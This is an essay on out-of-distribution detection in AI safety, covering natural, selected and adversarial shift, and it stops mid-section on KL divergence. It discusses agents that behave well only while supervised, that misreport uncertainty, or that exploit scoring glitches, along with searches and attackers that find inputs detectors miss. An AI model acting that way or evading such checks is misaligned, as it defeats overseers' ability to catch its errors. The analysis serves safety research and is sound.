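# Natural and adversarial distribution shift as evidence of safety progress in novelty detection

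## What novelty detection is asked to do, and how inputs come to change

Novelty detection is the task of deciding whether an input differs too much from a system's training data for the system's answer to be trusted. Machine learning researchers also call it out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, where a "distribution" is the range of inputs a system receives and how often it receives each. A detector typically runs alongside a classifier, a robot's controller or a language model and scores how unusual each input is. When the score is high, the system abstains, meaning it gives no answer and passes the input to a human or a safe fallback.

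Trained systems need novelty detection because they tend to fail without warning. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) gives the example of a speech recogniser trained on clean recordings, which performs very badly on noisy speech but often still reports high confidence. A more serious, hypothetical example from the same paper is an autonomous agent that overloads a power grid because it wrongly but confidently perceives that one region is short of power.

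### The tank classifier

Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues retell the usual illustration, a parable about tanks, in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a 2016 research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The US Army builds a neural network to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. It does so well on so little data that the researchers grow suspicious. They find that every photograph of a Soviet tank was taken on a sunny day and every photograph of an American tank on a cloudy one, so the network has learned to tell bright pictures from dark ones.

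The story of a neural network that was meant to detect tanks but learned brightness instead is almost certainly untrue. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects decades of retellings, which differ on the decade, the army, the camera and even whether there was a neural network. The story probably began at a conference in the early 1960s, where the computer scientist Edward Fredkin suggested from the audience that a tank-spotting network had only learned brightness. Nobody seems to have shown that he was right. But classifiers do make this kind of mistake. The essay quotes Thomas Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher whose students photographed 54 classes of insects in alcohol, one class at a time. Different bubbles formed in the alcohol on different days, and the classifier used the bubbles to tell the classes apart and ignored the insects.

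Taylor and colleagues use the parable to define the problem of inductive ambiguity identification, which means detecting when the training data fit several rules that disagree about the present case, and requesting clarification about which was meant. The photographs fit both "Soviet tank" and "bright picture", and nothing in them favours the rule the army had in mind. A better classifier would detect that its training set contains no Soviet tanks under cloud, and would request clarification. Formally, let $H$ be the set of plausible rules that fit the training data. An input $x$ is ambiguous if two rules $h$ and $h'$ in $H$ give it different labels, so that $h(x) \neq h'(x)$.

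The outcome depends on which rules count as "plausible". If $H$ contains only the brightness rule, no input is ambiguous and the classifier stays confidently wrong. If $H$ contains every rule that anyone could write down, every new photograph is ambiguous and triggers a query. A kind of failure that none of the rules represents, an unknown unknown, produces no disagreement among them.

Ambiguity and novelty overlap but are not quite the same. An American tank in sunshine is ambiguous, though only the combination is new. A Soviet tank in sunshine, photographed with an unfamiliar camera, may look novel even though both rules give it the same label. MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, a talk on the agenda, gives the example of a cat detector that was trained only on house cats and dogs and is then shown a wild cat. The animal is new to the detector, and the training pictures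 do not settle whether it counts as a cat, so it is both novel and ambiguous.

Amodei and colleagues had described nearly the same problem under the name "robustness to distributional change". A model learns from one distribution, $p_0$, and then works on another, $p^*$. It should often do well on $p^*$, and it should detect when it is doing badly so that it can act cautiously or request help. Taylor and colleagues regard the underlying technical challenge as identical, but their version is slightly broader because it includes cases where the training data do not determine what the operators want the system to pursue.

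### Who or what picks the inputs

In a more important extension of the example, the agenda supposes that the Soviets learn the classifier is in use and start to disguise their tanks, imperfectly, as American ones. Deploying the classifier has therefore changed its inputs. Most methods for deciding when to ask assume that later inputs resemble the training inputs, or at least come from a distribution that the learner can sample in advance. Their guarantees no longer hold when that assumption fails.

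In the autumn of 2023, Russian crews began to lay car tyres on the wings of parked bombers. The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* (2024) reports that Schuyler Moore, chief technology officer of US Central Command, said many computer-vision models then have difficulty recognising the planes. Moore's larger complaint was that retraining is too slow. If engineers need six months to retrain a model for tyres, the other side can put something else on the wings the next day.

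It therefore helps to sort changes in the inputs by who or what picks them.

Natural shift does not depend on the system or its detector. One example, mentioned in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020), is a crash-prediction program that is trained on summer data and then used when roads are snowy.

Agent-caused shift results from the actions of the system itself or of another agent in its environment. In an example from *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026), a navigation app predicts that a side road will be the fastest way home from a concert, and the road jams because enough drivers follow the advice. The paper surveys a field that began with *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo and colleagues, 2020), which formalised predictions that change what they predict. Agents that move about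 in the world cause this kind of shift all the time. An agent's policy can alter the situations it meets even when the rules of its environment stay fixed (*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, 2026).

Selected shift arises when search or training picks out whatever scores highest on some measure. Suppose a shopper sorts ten thousand used-car listings by price, lowest first. Wrecks and misprints are rare overall, but they fill the top of the sorted list. The sorting alone causes this shift, without any change to the cars or any cheating. *Embedded Agency* (2019) treats this as one form of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a statistical regularity to collapse once people use it for control. In the "extremal" form, hard optimization picks cases outside the typical range in which the measure and the goal went together.

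Adversarial shift occurs when someone chooses inputs to cause errors. Spammers, for example, commonly reword their messages to get past a filter. An attacker is adaptive if they tailor their inputs to the detector, as a spammer does by trying a message on the filter and rewording it based on the result.

The difference affects what a test set can represent. Under natural shift, new inputs follow a distribution $p^*$ that does not depend on $\theta$, the deployed system together with its detector, so last winter's roads are a fair guide to next winter's, whichever program is in the car. When deploying the system changes the inputs, they follow a distribution $D(\theta)$, and replacing the detector may also change what the new one has to detect. A selected input is found by searching the candidates for the $x$ with the largest score $s(x)$. An adaptive attacker runs a similar search with the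 system's error in place of $s$, and can repeat it for every new $\theta$.

These kinds of shift overlap. Loan applicants who rearrange their finances to get a better score from a bank's model are not exactly attackers, but they are responding to the model, and Kehrenberg and colleagues treat adversarial attacks as a special case of predictions that change their own inputs. Krueger and colleagues note that a news recommender can raise its accuracy by driving away readers whose clicks are hard to predict. That shift is agent-caused, and it is also selected if training favours versions of the recommender that cause it. The Soviet disguise is both adversarial and caused by another agent in the environment.

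Researchers more commonly sort shifts by statistical form. In *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025) distinguish selection bias (training inputs that do not represent the target population), spurious correlation (a non-causal link in the training data that later changes, like the one between sunshine and Soviet tanks) and label shift (a change in how common each answer is). Their "selection bias" concerns how the training data was collected and is different from selected shift. The scheme is useful for repairing a model, but it does not separate natural from adversarial shift, because a cloudy week and an enemy's coat of paint can break the same correlation.

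The origin of a shift also doesn't determine how much harm it does. Snow can kill people, and many changes caused by agents are welcome. For example, a good collision alarm prevents the crashes it predicts, which makes its predictions false. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* adds that no general rule links the size of a distributional difference to the risk of catastrophe.

### Zero mistakes and average scores

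Taylor and colleagues want guarantees that, after a certain period, the system makes "zero significant mistakes", because one small mistake in a safety-critical system can have catastrophic consequences. They grant that this may seem extreme by the standards of ordinary machine learning, but cite a precedent in KWIK ("Knows What It Knows") learning, a framework for learners that may decline to answer. A system that always abstained would make no mistakes but would be useless, so they also want the system to query its user only when necessary.

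A conformal predictor gives a set of possible labels for each input and, under certain assumptions, the set contains the true label about 95% of the time. Over 10,000 decisions, roughly 500 sets would lack the true label. This average error rate is excellent for many purposes, but Taylor and colleagues judge it insufficient for theirs because even a single error could be highly undesirable. The guarantee also requires, roughly, that the order in which examples arrive carry no information. An enemy who starts painting tanks after the classifier goes into service violates that assumption.

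Researchers mostly measure progress in novelty detection with averages. The miss rate is the share of novel inputs that the detector accepts as familiar, and the false-alarm rate is the share of familiar inputs that it flags as novel. For example, a detector might give five familiar inputs strangeness scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6, and four novel inputs scores of 0.4, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. If it flags everything above 0.65, it raises no false alarms but accepts one of the four novel inputs, a miss rate of 25%. If the threshold drops to 0.35, it misses no novel inputs but flags two of the five familiar ones, a false-alarm rate of 40%.

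Because the threshold has to be chosen, researchers like a measure that doesn't need one. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly drawn novel input scores higher than a randomly drawn familiar one. The example has 4 × 5 = 20 pairs of novel and familiar inputs. The novel input scores higher in all but two of them (the novel input at 0.4 scores below the familiar ones at 0.5 and 0.6), so the AUROC is 18/20, or 0.90. Guessing would give 0.5, and perfect separation would give 1. Many papers also report the miss rate at a 5% false-alarm rate, usually called FPR95.

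These numbers all weight each novel input by how often it appears in the test. Now suppose that every novel input is the one with score 0.4, because an opponent chose it or a search happened to favour it. At the threshold of 0.65, the miss rate rises from 25% to 100%. The detector hasn't changed, and its AUROC on the old test set is still 0.90. The lower threshold of 0.35 would catch this input, but it would fail once someone found a novel input that scores below it.

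### Conservative concepts

Asking a human is not always possible, and some systems make things as well as classify them. For these cases the agenda proposes conservative concepts as a companion to ambiguity identification. A conservative concept of a category leaves out highly atypical examples and edge cases. MIRI's *New paper*, which announced the agenda, illustrates the difference with a cooking robot that finds the fridge nearly empty and has to decide whether the cat is food. A robot that identifies ambiguities notices that its training does not settle the question and asks its operator. A robot with a conservative concept of food assumes that cats are not food, because underestimating how many things are food is the safer mistake.

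The hard part is deciding how narrow the rule for a category should be. The wiki entry *conservative concept* gives the example of a category of numbers that includes 3, 5, 13 and 19. The simple rule "all odd numbers" covers them but also admits −1 and 9^999. The rule "only 3, 5, 13 and 19" admits nothing else, so it is useless for finding a further case. A conservative concept should fall somewhere between the two, such as "odd numbers between 3 and 19" or "primes between 3 and 19". Taylor and colleagues make the same point with 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects. The simplest rule that separates them might admit an extremely tiny screwdriver that is cheap to make but useless, while the narrowest rule admits only the screwdrivers in the training set and so forbids making another.

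Taylor and colleagues suggest that ambiguity identification could define the conservative concept as the set of unambiguously positive cases. In the notation of the tank example, these are the inputs that every plausible rule in $H$ labels positive. Disagreement among the rules then both identifies ambiguous cases and limits the conservative concept, and the designer decides whether a disputed case goes to a human or counts as a "no". However, the system will reject some perfectly good sandwiches, screwdrivers and so on. The proposal also still requires deciding which rules are plausible, and in 2016 its proponents were unsure whether "conservative" describes a single natural property.

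Conservative concepts are attractive because nobody has to list every danger in advance. A robot with a simple concept of a burrito needs to see burritos containing botulinum toxin, ricin, radioactive iodine and every other poison marked as bad, and its designers may not think of them all. A robot with a conservative concept would ideally stay close to the wholesome burritos it has seen.

A machine that makes whatever its classifier rates most highly as a burrito is searching for high-scoring inputs, so the shift in what its classifier sees is a product of selection. Taylor and colleagues observe that the negative examples in training poorly represent the edge cases such a search finds. They also reported in 2016 that after many correctly labelled adversarial examples were added to the training set, new ones could still be found that fooled neural networks. The entry on conservative concepts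 adds that even a simple, narrow concept might contain a dangerous instance, which a search could find under enough optimization pressure.

The question is how strong the evidence is that a system which flags naturally changed inputs will also flag inputs that come from a capable agent's actions, a search or an opponent.

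## Arguments for and against counting benchmark progress as safety progress

Researchers disagree about the strength of this evidence partly because they disagree about what causes AI safety failures. If most failures happen because systems meet situations their training did not cover, a better detector of unfamiliar situations helps with most of them. But a better average score is much weaker evidence of progress if the failures that matter happen because something searches for inputs the detector misses.

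### Safety failures as misgeneralization

Benjamin Plaut, an AI safety researcher, argues that many safety failures are cases of misgeneralization, in which a system behaves wrongly because the conditions of its use differ from those of its training. His simplified argument is that somebody chose to deploy the system, so it presumably behaved acceptably in training. If it then does something bad, the likely cause is some difference between training and use. He includes harms ranging from medical errors and car crashes to rogue AI.

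Rogue AI is the surprising item on that list, since people usually attribute it to an agent having the wrong goal. Plaut prefers to define alignment by behaviour, because nobody can observe a goal directly. Suppose a company wants an agent that makes paperclips within the law, but the agent learns only to make paperclips. It may behave well while people supervise it and break the law once they stop. Plaut considers the change from supervised to unsupervised a critical distribution shift.

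Plaut considers several alternatives to a detector and finds each incomplete. Developers cannot train a system on every situation, because new ones keep arising. They also cannot train it to always generalise correctly, because the training data sometimes don't determine the correct answer. For example, a coffee-making robot that has only seen uncluttered worktops cannot tell whether breaking a vase is good, bad or neutral. Constant human supervision becomes impractical as the number of agents grows. Plaut therefore wants agents that recognise unfamiliar situations, ask for help and act cautiously until it arrives. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024), which he co-wrote, takes the same approach.

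*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) contains a general version of the vase problem. For any condition $E$ that holds throughout training and stops holding in use, "saferous" can be defined as "safe while $E$ holds, dangerous otherwise". The training examples fit "safe" and "saferous" equally well, just as the tank photographs fitted both rules.

Countless conditions stop holding when a system goes into use, starting with the date, and a detector that flagged all of them would flag everything. In a discussion of Daniel Dewey's post *my understanding of the alignment problem*, a commenter named Richard objects to the concept of distribution shift on similar grounds. Everything in the real world shifts all the time, he writes, so the concept doesn't narrow anything down. And if "shift" covers any situation that did not come up in training, every catastrophe counts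 as shift by definition, since the agent caused no catastrophes in training. Richard thinks the danger comes from the agent's cognition, because a model could stay in one environment, become more intelligent, and realise that it could turn on its developers.

Dewey replies that the framing still distinguishes two kinds of failure. Either the model behaved badly in training and the evaluators did not notice, or nobody trained it on a similar enough situation. Richard seems right that the word "shift" explains little. But Plaut's programme can still work as long as detectors can identify the changes that affect what the system ought to do. Plaut also concedes that his framing omits some failures, including faults too rare to show up in training and harms that arise when individually safe agents interact.

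A more difficult objection is that a misaligned agent would not report its uncertainty. Plaut accepts that such an agent would probably misreport it and avoid asking for help, but he intends the method for training, not for catching misaligned agents after deployment. He argues that developers should design the agent to be uncertain about its true objective, so that it has a reason to ask for help and learn more about that objective. This training could continue after deployment.

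The reply is reasonable, but it limits the method to cases where training instils the uncertainty before the agent settles on a goal of its own. No image benchmark measures whether that has happened.

Plaut also does not treat progress on image benchmarks as progress on his own problem. He observes that researchers have studied detection widely for image classification but much less for agents, where he sees the greatest risks, and he expects less from further general-purpose detectors. In his experiments with the video game CoinRun, sophisticated detectors did worse than a simple rule for when to ask for help. One can therefore consistently believe that shift detection is a core safety problem and that most published gains in it do little to solve that problem.

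The framing also groups different kinds of shift under one name. *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey, separates goal misgeneralization, in which the old and new distributions are taken as given, from shift that an AI system causes in pursuit of reward. The line is not sharp, since *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) had already applied the idea of goal misgeneralization to shifts that agents cause. It was also unclear at the time how often systems learn wrong goals in this way. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) judged the evidence that they do weak even though distribution shift was common, partly because researchers could observe only what a system did and not what goal, if any, it had learned.

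### Optimizers and the cases a detector misses

Taylor and colleagues point out that greater capability can make a system less likely to do what its designers intended, because smarter systems are better at finding loopholes in training procedures and tests. For example, a program rewarded for its video game score will ignore the game if it finds a glitch that yields a huge score, and exploit the glitch instead. They therefore consider a safety method unsatisfactory in the long term if it depends on the system not discovering some fact or strategy. A novelty detector with gaps has this problem whenever the system would gain by evading it.

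Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote the agenda, illustrated the idea with numbers in MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a fictional dialogue between a computer security expert and a philanthropist. A program that accepts one kilobyte of input has about $2^{8{,}000}$, or roughly $10^{2{,}400}$, possible inputs. Suppose that $10^{100}$ of these make it misbehave and that it receives a billion inputs every second. If the inputs it receives are unrelated to the ones that cause trouble, it will never receive a bad one, because only one input in $10^{2{,}300}$ is bad and a program running since the Big Bang would have received fewer than $10^{27}$. An intelligent adversary who understands the program may still find a bad input.

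The expert in the dialogue adds that the "optimization part" matters more than the adversary part. Any process that systematically favours strange states can reach them, whether or not anyone means harm, so the argument covers selected shift as well as attacks. But the numbers are invented. They show only that a detector can have a perfect record on random inputs while an enormous number of bad inputs exist, not that real detectors are like this. A search also needs some clue about where to look, since blind guessing would do no better than the random inputs did.

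In *Edge instantiation*, a wiki entry last edited in 2016, Yudkowsky explains why searches tend to find strange solutions. If an agent's goal is to produce as many human smiles as possible, the highest-scoring plan makes each smile as small as possible, filling the universe with molecular smiley faces. Ruling out one bad plan tends to lead the agent to another. An agent told to fill a cauldron might flood the workplace. If its operators then forbid it to move more than 50 kilograms of material, it can build other agents to carry the water.

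Yudkowsky expects that while systems are weak, such failures will be absent, or mild and apparently easy to fix. Developers who trusted early tests would then wrongly believe they had dealt with the problem. If he is right, weak systems should give good results whether or not the problem has a solution, which also makes his prediction hard to refute with those results.

Yudkowsky's dialogue contrasts "ordinary paranoia", which means imagining attacks and blocking them, with a "security mindset", which means removing assumptions that might turn out to be false. An ordinarily paranoid programmer hides the password file, while one with a security mindset stores only a one-way scramble of each password, so that a thief who reads the file still cannot log in. By this standard, adding detectors to an AI that runs a dangerous search is ordinary paranoia. Yudkowsky would instead have the system wait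 for an operator's approval before it uses any new capability, and he thinks nobody should build a system that runs a search which would do harm if it succeeded.

Critics of the analogy with computer security replied in 2023 that past gains in capability had been fairly smooth and had not made existing alignment techniques useless, and that they expected this to continue. Their argument carries weight if the next systems resemble the last ones, which Yudkowsky disputes.

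Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI from human feedback, shares the concern about averages but is more hopeful. He argued in 2018 that powerful systems might quickly cause irreversible damage, so good average performance on the training distribution is not enough and they must never fail too badly, even on new distributions. One way to work towards this is adversarial training, in which an adversary searches for inputs that cause catastrophes and developers then train the system on them. However, failures get harder to find as the search goes on. If, as Christiano imagines, the $N$th failure takes $2^N$ seconds to find, a day of searching turns up 16 failures and a year only 24. Further failures would still occur in the world, which is far more complex than any training procedure. He thought that formal verification and tools for inspecting a model's internal workings might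 help, and saw difficulties in every approach but no convincing deal-breaker.

Average scores can mislead even without an adversary. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* observes that a system usually spends more time in use than in training, so a tiny, constant rate of catastrophe can go undetected in tests and still lead to disaster in use. For example, at a rate of one catastrophic action per ten million tasks, a million test tasks would probably reveal none, but ten billion tasks in use would produce about a thousand.

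The researchers want to estimate such risks without first having to find a bad input. Suppose an action is catastrophic only when 20 features of the network are all active, and each is active one time in a hundred. Multiplying gives a probability of $(1/100)^{20} = 10^{-40}$. This assumes the features are independent, and an attacker would look for the one input that activates them all. When the centre published the proposal, the proposed methods had not yet beaten existing sampling techniques.

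### Separate hazards and realistic attackers

In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues treat rare events and adversaries as different problems that need different tests. Their examples of rare events include a stop sign held upside down by a traffic officer and the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading systems wiped out about a trillion dollars of stock value within minutes. They recommend testing for such events with unusual and extreme shifts, especially "wild" ones that cause large drops in accuracy. For adversaries, they recommend testing with attacks the defender has not seen before and attacks whose changes people can plainly see, because someone disguising malware has no need to keep the changes small.

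A table in the paper matches each research problem to the hazards it reduces. Work on rare events gets credit for unknown unknowns and long tails but not for adversaries and deception, and the reverse is true of adversarial robustness. Anomaly detection, which includes novelty detection, gets credit for every hazard in the table and is the only problem the paper gives top marks for both importance and tractability. A good score against one hazard does not necessarily carry over to another, however. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that detection could become especially hard when malicious users apply machine learning to evade it.

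The division also classifies some cases oddly. The Flash Crash counts as a rare event, although trading programs caused it. Selected shift is classed as adversarial. If one neural network defines a goal and another is used to maximize it, the second is rewarded for exploiting the first one's errors, so Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that learned goals must be robust to adversaries. They also think the two fields need not stay separate, because systems built for the worst case may cope better with accidents, and future adversaries might strike during rare events.

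Adversarial tests can be just as unrealistic as natural ones. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argued that most defences against manipulated images addressed no specific security threat. The standard test gave the attacker a random image and allowed only tiny changes to its pixels. The researchers could not find a real system for which that restriction made sense. For example, a pirate who streams a pay-per-view boxing match can crop the picture as much as viewers will tolerate, and someone who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over.

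They ask researchers to state what the attacker wants, what the attacker knows about the system, which inputs the attacker can produce, and who moves first. The order of moves matters a great deal for detection. If the attackers' method does not depend on the defender's model, the defender can train on samples of their inputs. If attackers adapt to the model, there is no fixed distribution to learn. Many image detectors had already failed once attackers took them into account.

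One of the paper's tests shows how narrow a success can be. At the time, the best defence for a standard set of handwritten digits had withstood every attack within the usual limits on pixel changes. Gilmer and colleagues changed only the background pixels, but by as much as they liked, and the defended model got every image wrong. They also drew a single line across the image at a random angle, which required no knowledge of the model. It took a median of six attempts to make the model err.

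In the simplest attack, which the paper calls the test set attack, the attacker submits ordinary, unmodified inputs and hopes that the model gets one wrong. Many defences of the period made models less accurate on ordinary images, and so more vulnerable to this attack than undefended models. Even a tiny error rate on ordinary inputs gives limited protection. On one artificial dataset, an attacker could reliably find mistakes in a model whose test error was below one in a hundred million.

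Ian Goodfellow, a co-author, disagreed with part of this analysis. He thought the total volume of errors mattered less than how often they occur in ordinary use and, for security, how easily an attacker can find and repeat them. On this view, the right trade-off depends on how often attackers are present. In one comparison the paper reproduces, a defended model was worth its extra mistakes on ordinary images only if attackers of the assumed kind were present at least 7.1% of the time.

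### When a benchmark result is evidence

A result supports a claim only if the result is likelier when the claim is true than when it is false. Let $S$ be the claim that researchers are solving detection for inputs produced by an agent, a search or an opponent, and let $B$ be the observation that detectors have improved on natural-shift benchmarks. Bayes' rule then gives

$$\frac{P(S \mid B)}{P(\text{not } S \mid B)} = \frac{P(B \mid S)}{P(B \mid \text{not } S)} \times \frac{P(S)}{P(\text{not } S)}.$$

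The first fraction on the right, the likelihood ratio, measures the strength of the evidence. If it equals 1, the benchmark result does not change the probability of the claim, however large the improvement.

Suppose, for illustration, that someone gives $S$ a probability of 20% and expects benchmark scores to improve with probability 95% if $S$ is true and 80% if it is false. The probability of $S$ then rises to about 23% if the scores improve and falls to about 6% if they do not. Improvement changes the probability little because it was likely either way, while failure to improve is four times as likely if the problem is not being solved.

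The test set attack gives a practical reason to expect this asymmetry. An attacker can use any natural input that the detector already misses, provided that the attacker can obtain such inputs and gain something from them. Detecting a natural input correctly rules out this attack only for that input. A detector that accepts a naturally snow-covered road as familiar is unlikely to do better when an attacker chooses the road.

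The 80% in the example is also plausible. Researchers tune their methods to the benchmarks they report. Gilmer and colleagues note that the best defences against tiny pixel changes optimized that measure more or less directly and did not seem to carry over to other attacks. Hendrycks and colleagues observed that the performance of many systems depended largely on the amount of data and the number of parameters. If larger models also detect natural novelty better, benchmark scores will rise with general capability, and so will the ability to find loopholes that worries Taylor and colleagues.

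Several successes are not necessarily independent evidence. Ten independent results with the likelihoods above would raise the probability of $S$ from 20% to about 58%. But if all ten benchmarks use natural images and reward the same features, they will tend to succeed or fail together, and the tenth result will add almost no evidence. The dialogue on security makes the same point about hiding a password behind seven keys, because someone who has obtained the first two has probably found a way to read them all.

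The asymmetry can also disappear. $P(B \mid S)$ drops if the methods that withstand attack lose some performance on natural inputs, as many of the defences in Gilmer and colleagues' survey did. At 80% in the example, the benchmark gives no evidence about $S$, and below that a rising score would count slightly against $S$. A poor score can also have a harmless cause, such as a cautious threshold that raises many false alarms.

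A more informative benchmark is one that detectors would probably fail if the problem were unsolved. Wild shifts, attacks unknown to the defender and attackers who may study the detector all help, because they make success less likely by luck or tuning. But passing them is still not proof. Arbital's *AI safety mindset*, a wiki page, compares a security designer with a bridge builder. The builder needs one design that stands up. The security designer needs a design $d$ such that every attack $a$ within the opponents' reach fails:

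$$\exists d \; \forall a : \; a \text{ fails against } d.$$

The failure of every attack so far is evidence for such a claim, but only probabilistic evidence, because the next attack may be different.

### The facts in dispute

Much of the disagreement comes down to what numbers to put into Bayes' rule, and those depend on facts about AI systems.

Whether benchmark progress is evidence of safety progress depends partly on how much detecting accidental novelty overlaps with detecting novelty chosen by an adversary. If both rely on the same internal features, methods that rank highly on natural benchmarks should also rank highly under attack, and the probability of benchmark progress without safety progress, $P(B \mid \text{not } S)$, is low. That probability is high if detectors succeed on natural images through cues that an optimizer can easily fake. Researchers can measure the overlap by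 running the same detectors on both kinds of input.

It also matters how hard an optimizer will search for inputs that fool the detector. Yudkowsky's argument is strongest when the optimizer is powerful, has information about the detector, and has dangerous inputs to find. It is much weaker when the optimizer is a spammer with a few attempts and no knowledge of the filter. The timing of misalignment matters too. Plaut's method needs an agent that is still open to correction when it learns to ask for help. An agent that already has misaligned goals to hide could instead learn when asking looks good.

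Whether benchmark progress counts as safety progress also depends on whether mistakes can be undone. In *low stakes alignment*, Christiano describes a setting in which no single decision matters much and developers can keep collecting data and retraining before anything irreversibly bad happens. When the inputs change, the system may behave poorly for a while, but it eventually adapts. In that setting, average performance is a reasonable target even under distribution shift, and a detector that misses fewer inputs on average makes the system safer. This argument may not hold if one missed input can cause irreversible harm, because there may be no chance to retrain.

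## How far a low miss rate on natural inputs limits misses on selected ones

Selection often draws on the same inputs as the test and only changes how often each one appears. In that case, a low miss rate in the test limits misses after selection. The limit depends on the miss rate and on how strongly selection favours any one input.

### The density-ratio bound

Let $P$ be the distribution of inputs in the test and $Q$ their distribution after selection. For simplicity, suppose that every input is novel, and let $M$ be the set of inputs that the detector misses. Its miss rate in the test is $\varepsilon = P(M)$. Suppose also that selection makes no input more than $W$ times likelier. In other words, the density ratio $Q(x)/P(x)$ never exceeds $W$. Adding up over the missed inputs gives

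$$Q(M) = \sum_{x \in M} Q(x) \;\leq\; W \sum_{x \in M} P(x) = W\varepsilon.$$

For example, if a detector misses one input in a thousand and selection makes no input more than 20 times as likely, the miss rate after selection is at most 2%. The bound holds regardless of how the detector works or what the selection is for. It also holds when only some inputs are novel, if $\varepsilon$ is the share of all inputs that are both novel and missed.

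The bound $W\varepsilon$ is a worst case, reached when selection makes every missed input exactly $W$ times as likely. The true miss rate can be much lower, and it stays at $\varepsilon$ if selection is unrelated to what the detector misses. Once $W\varepsilon$ passes 1, the bound is useless, since no miss rate exceeds 100%.

### Picking the best of n

Best-of-$n$ sampling, about the simplest kind of search, draws $n$ candidates from $P$, scores them and keeps the highest-scoring one. Developers use it to improve language models' answers, and others use it to get past the models' safeguards, as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) note in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*. The selected input must be one of the $n$ draws, and any particular input is at most $n$ times as likely to appear in $n$ draws as in one. So $W$ is at most $n$, whatever the score measures.

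Beirami and colleagues also derive the exact distribution. Let $F(x)$ be the probability that a random draw scores no higher than $x$, and $F^-(x)$ the probability that it scores strictly lower. If no two inputs tie, best-of-$n$ returns $x$ with probability

$$F(x)^n - F^-(x)^n,$$

because the winner is $x$ when all $n$ draws score no higher than $x$ but not all of them score lower. An input with probability $p$ and the highest score of all therefore wins with probability $1 - (1-p)^n$. This is close to $np$ when the input is rare, so rare, high-scoring inputs come close to the full factor of $n$. Common ones cannot. If there are only two possible outputs and they are equally likely, $W$ never exceeds 2, however many draws the program makes.

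Now suppose the missed inputs score higher than all the others. The program then ends on a missed input if the detector would miss at least one of the $n$ candidates, which happens with probability $1 - (1-\varepsilon)^n$.

| Candidates $n$ | Bound $n\varepsilon$ for $\varepsilon = 0.001$ | Chance of a miss, $\varepsilon = 0.001$ | Chance of a miss, $\varepsilon = 0.000001$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.0% | 0.001% |
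| 100 | 10% | 9.5% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 63% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | none | over 99.99% | 1.0% |

A detector that catches 999 novel inputs in 1,000 thus gives almost no protection against a search through 10,000 candidates if the search favours inputs the detector misses. If the score is instead unrelated to the misses, the chance of picking a missed input stays at 0.1% in every row. If the missed inputs score lowest, the program will almost never pick one, because that would require all $n$ candidates to be missed inputs.

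There is some reason to expect the bad case, because a score learned from data and a detector can both be wrong about inputs that were rare in the data. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025), a theoretical paper on choosing among a language model's answers, proves a lower bound on the harm with an example in which the score is wrong about answers that the model rarely gives, and a large $n$ makes those answers more likely to appear among the samples. The paper also proves stronger guarantees for best-of-$n$ when the largest density ratio, which it calls the "uniform coverage coefficient", is limited. Experiments on over-optimized reward models have measured how often real scores and real errors coincide.

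### Quantilizers

A designer can also fix $W$ in advance. Jessica Taylor, a co-author of the MIRI agenda, proposed doing this with a quantilizer in a 2016 workshop paper. A quantilizer is an agent that starts from a trusted distribution of actions, ranks them by expected utility, and picks at random from the top fraction $q$. The trusted distribution might weight actions by how likely a human is to take them.

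No action in the top fraction becomes more than $1/q$ times likelier, and the agent never takes the others. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, states this as a lemma. For a trusted distribution $D$ and a quantilizer $Q_q$,

$$Q_q(a) \leq \frac{D(a)}{q} \quad \text{for every action } a.$$

So $W$ is at most $1/q$. If a detector misses one action in 100,000 under the trusted distribution, it misses at most one in 1,000 selected actions when $q$ is 1%. The same bound applies to average cost. According to MIRI's summary of Taylor's result, the average cost of relying on a quantilizer that picks from the top 10% is at most ten times that of relying on the trusted distribution.

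A seemingly simpler design, an agent that stops at "good enough", can still favour a plan that no human would consider, because a threshold on the score puts no limit on $W$. Taylor and colleagues give the example of an agent told to make at least 1,234,567 paper clips with 99.9% probability. The first plan it finds might be to make as many as physically possible, and that plan meets the threshold.

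Finding a suitable trusted distribution is the difficult part. An action drawn at random from the whole distribution has to be safe, and one drawn at random from its top 1% has to have a good chance of solving the task. If only one trusted action in a million would solve the task, $q$ has to be about one in a million, and $W$ rises to a million. Quantilizers also behave poorly when they choose repeatedly, because six independent choices, each from the top 10%, can make a particular sequence of actions $10^6$ times likelier than it is under the trusted distribution.

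Carey tested quantilizers in three simulated environments with misleading scores. In Video Pinball, a player can score many points by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which Carey treated as unwanted. Agents that maximized the misleading score exploited it in all three environments, and the quantilizers achieved more of what the designer wanted. A quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ also clearly beat plain imitation of human players at Hopper, a task in which a simulated robot hops forward. Quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two environments, including Video Pinball, the only one of the three to which the theoretical guarantee applied. The quantilizers had to learn from between 380 and 3,835 recorded games, so they only approximated the ones in the theorem.

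### When only the KL divergence is limited

The usual way to keep a language model close to a trusted one during training limits a different quantity, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is the average, over the new distribution, of the logarithm of the density ratio:

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, P) = \sum_x Q(x) \ln \frac{Q(x)}{P(x)}.$$

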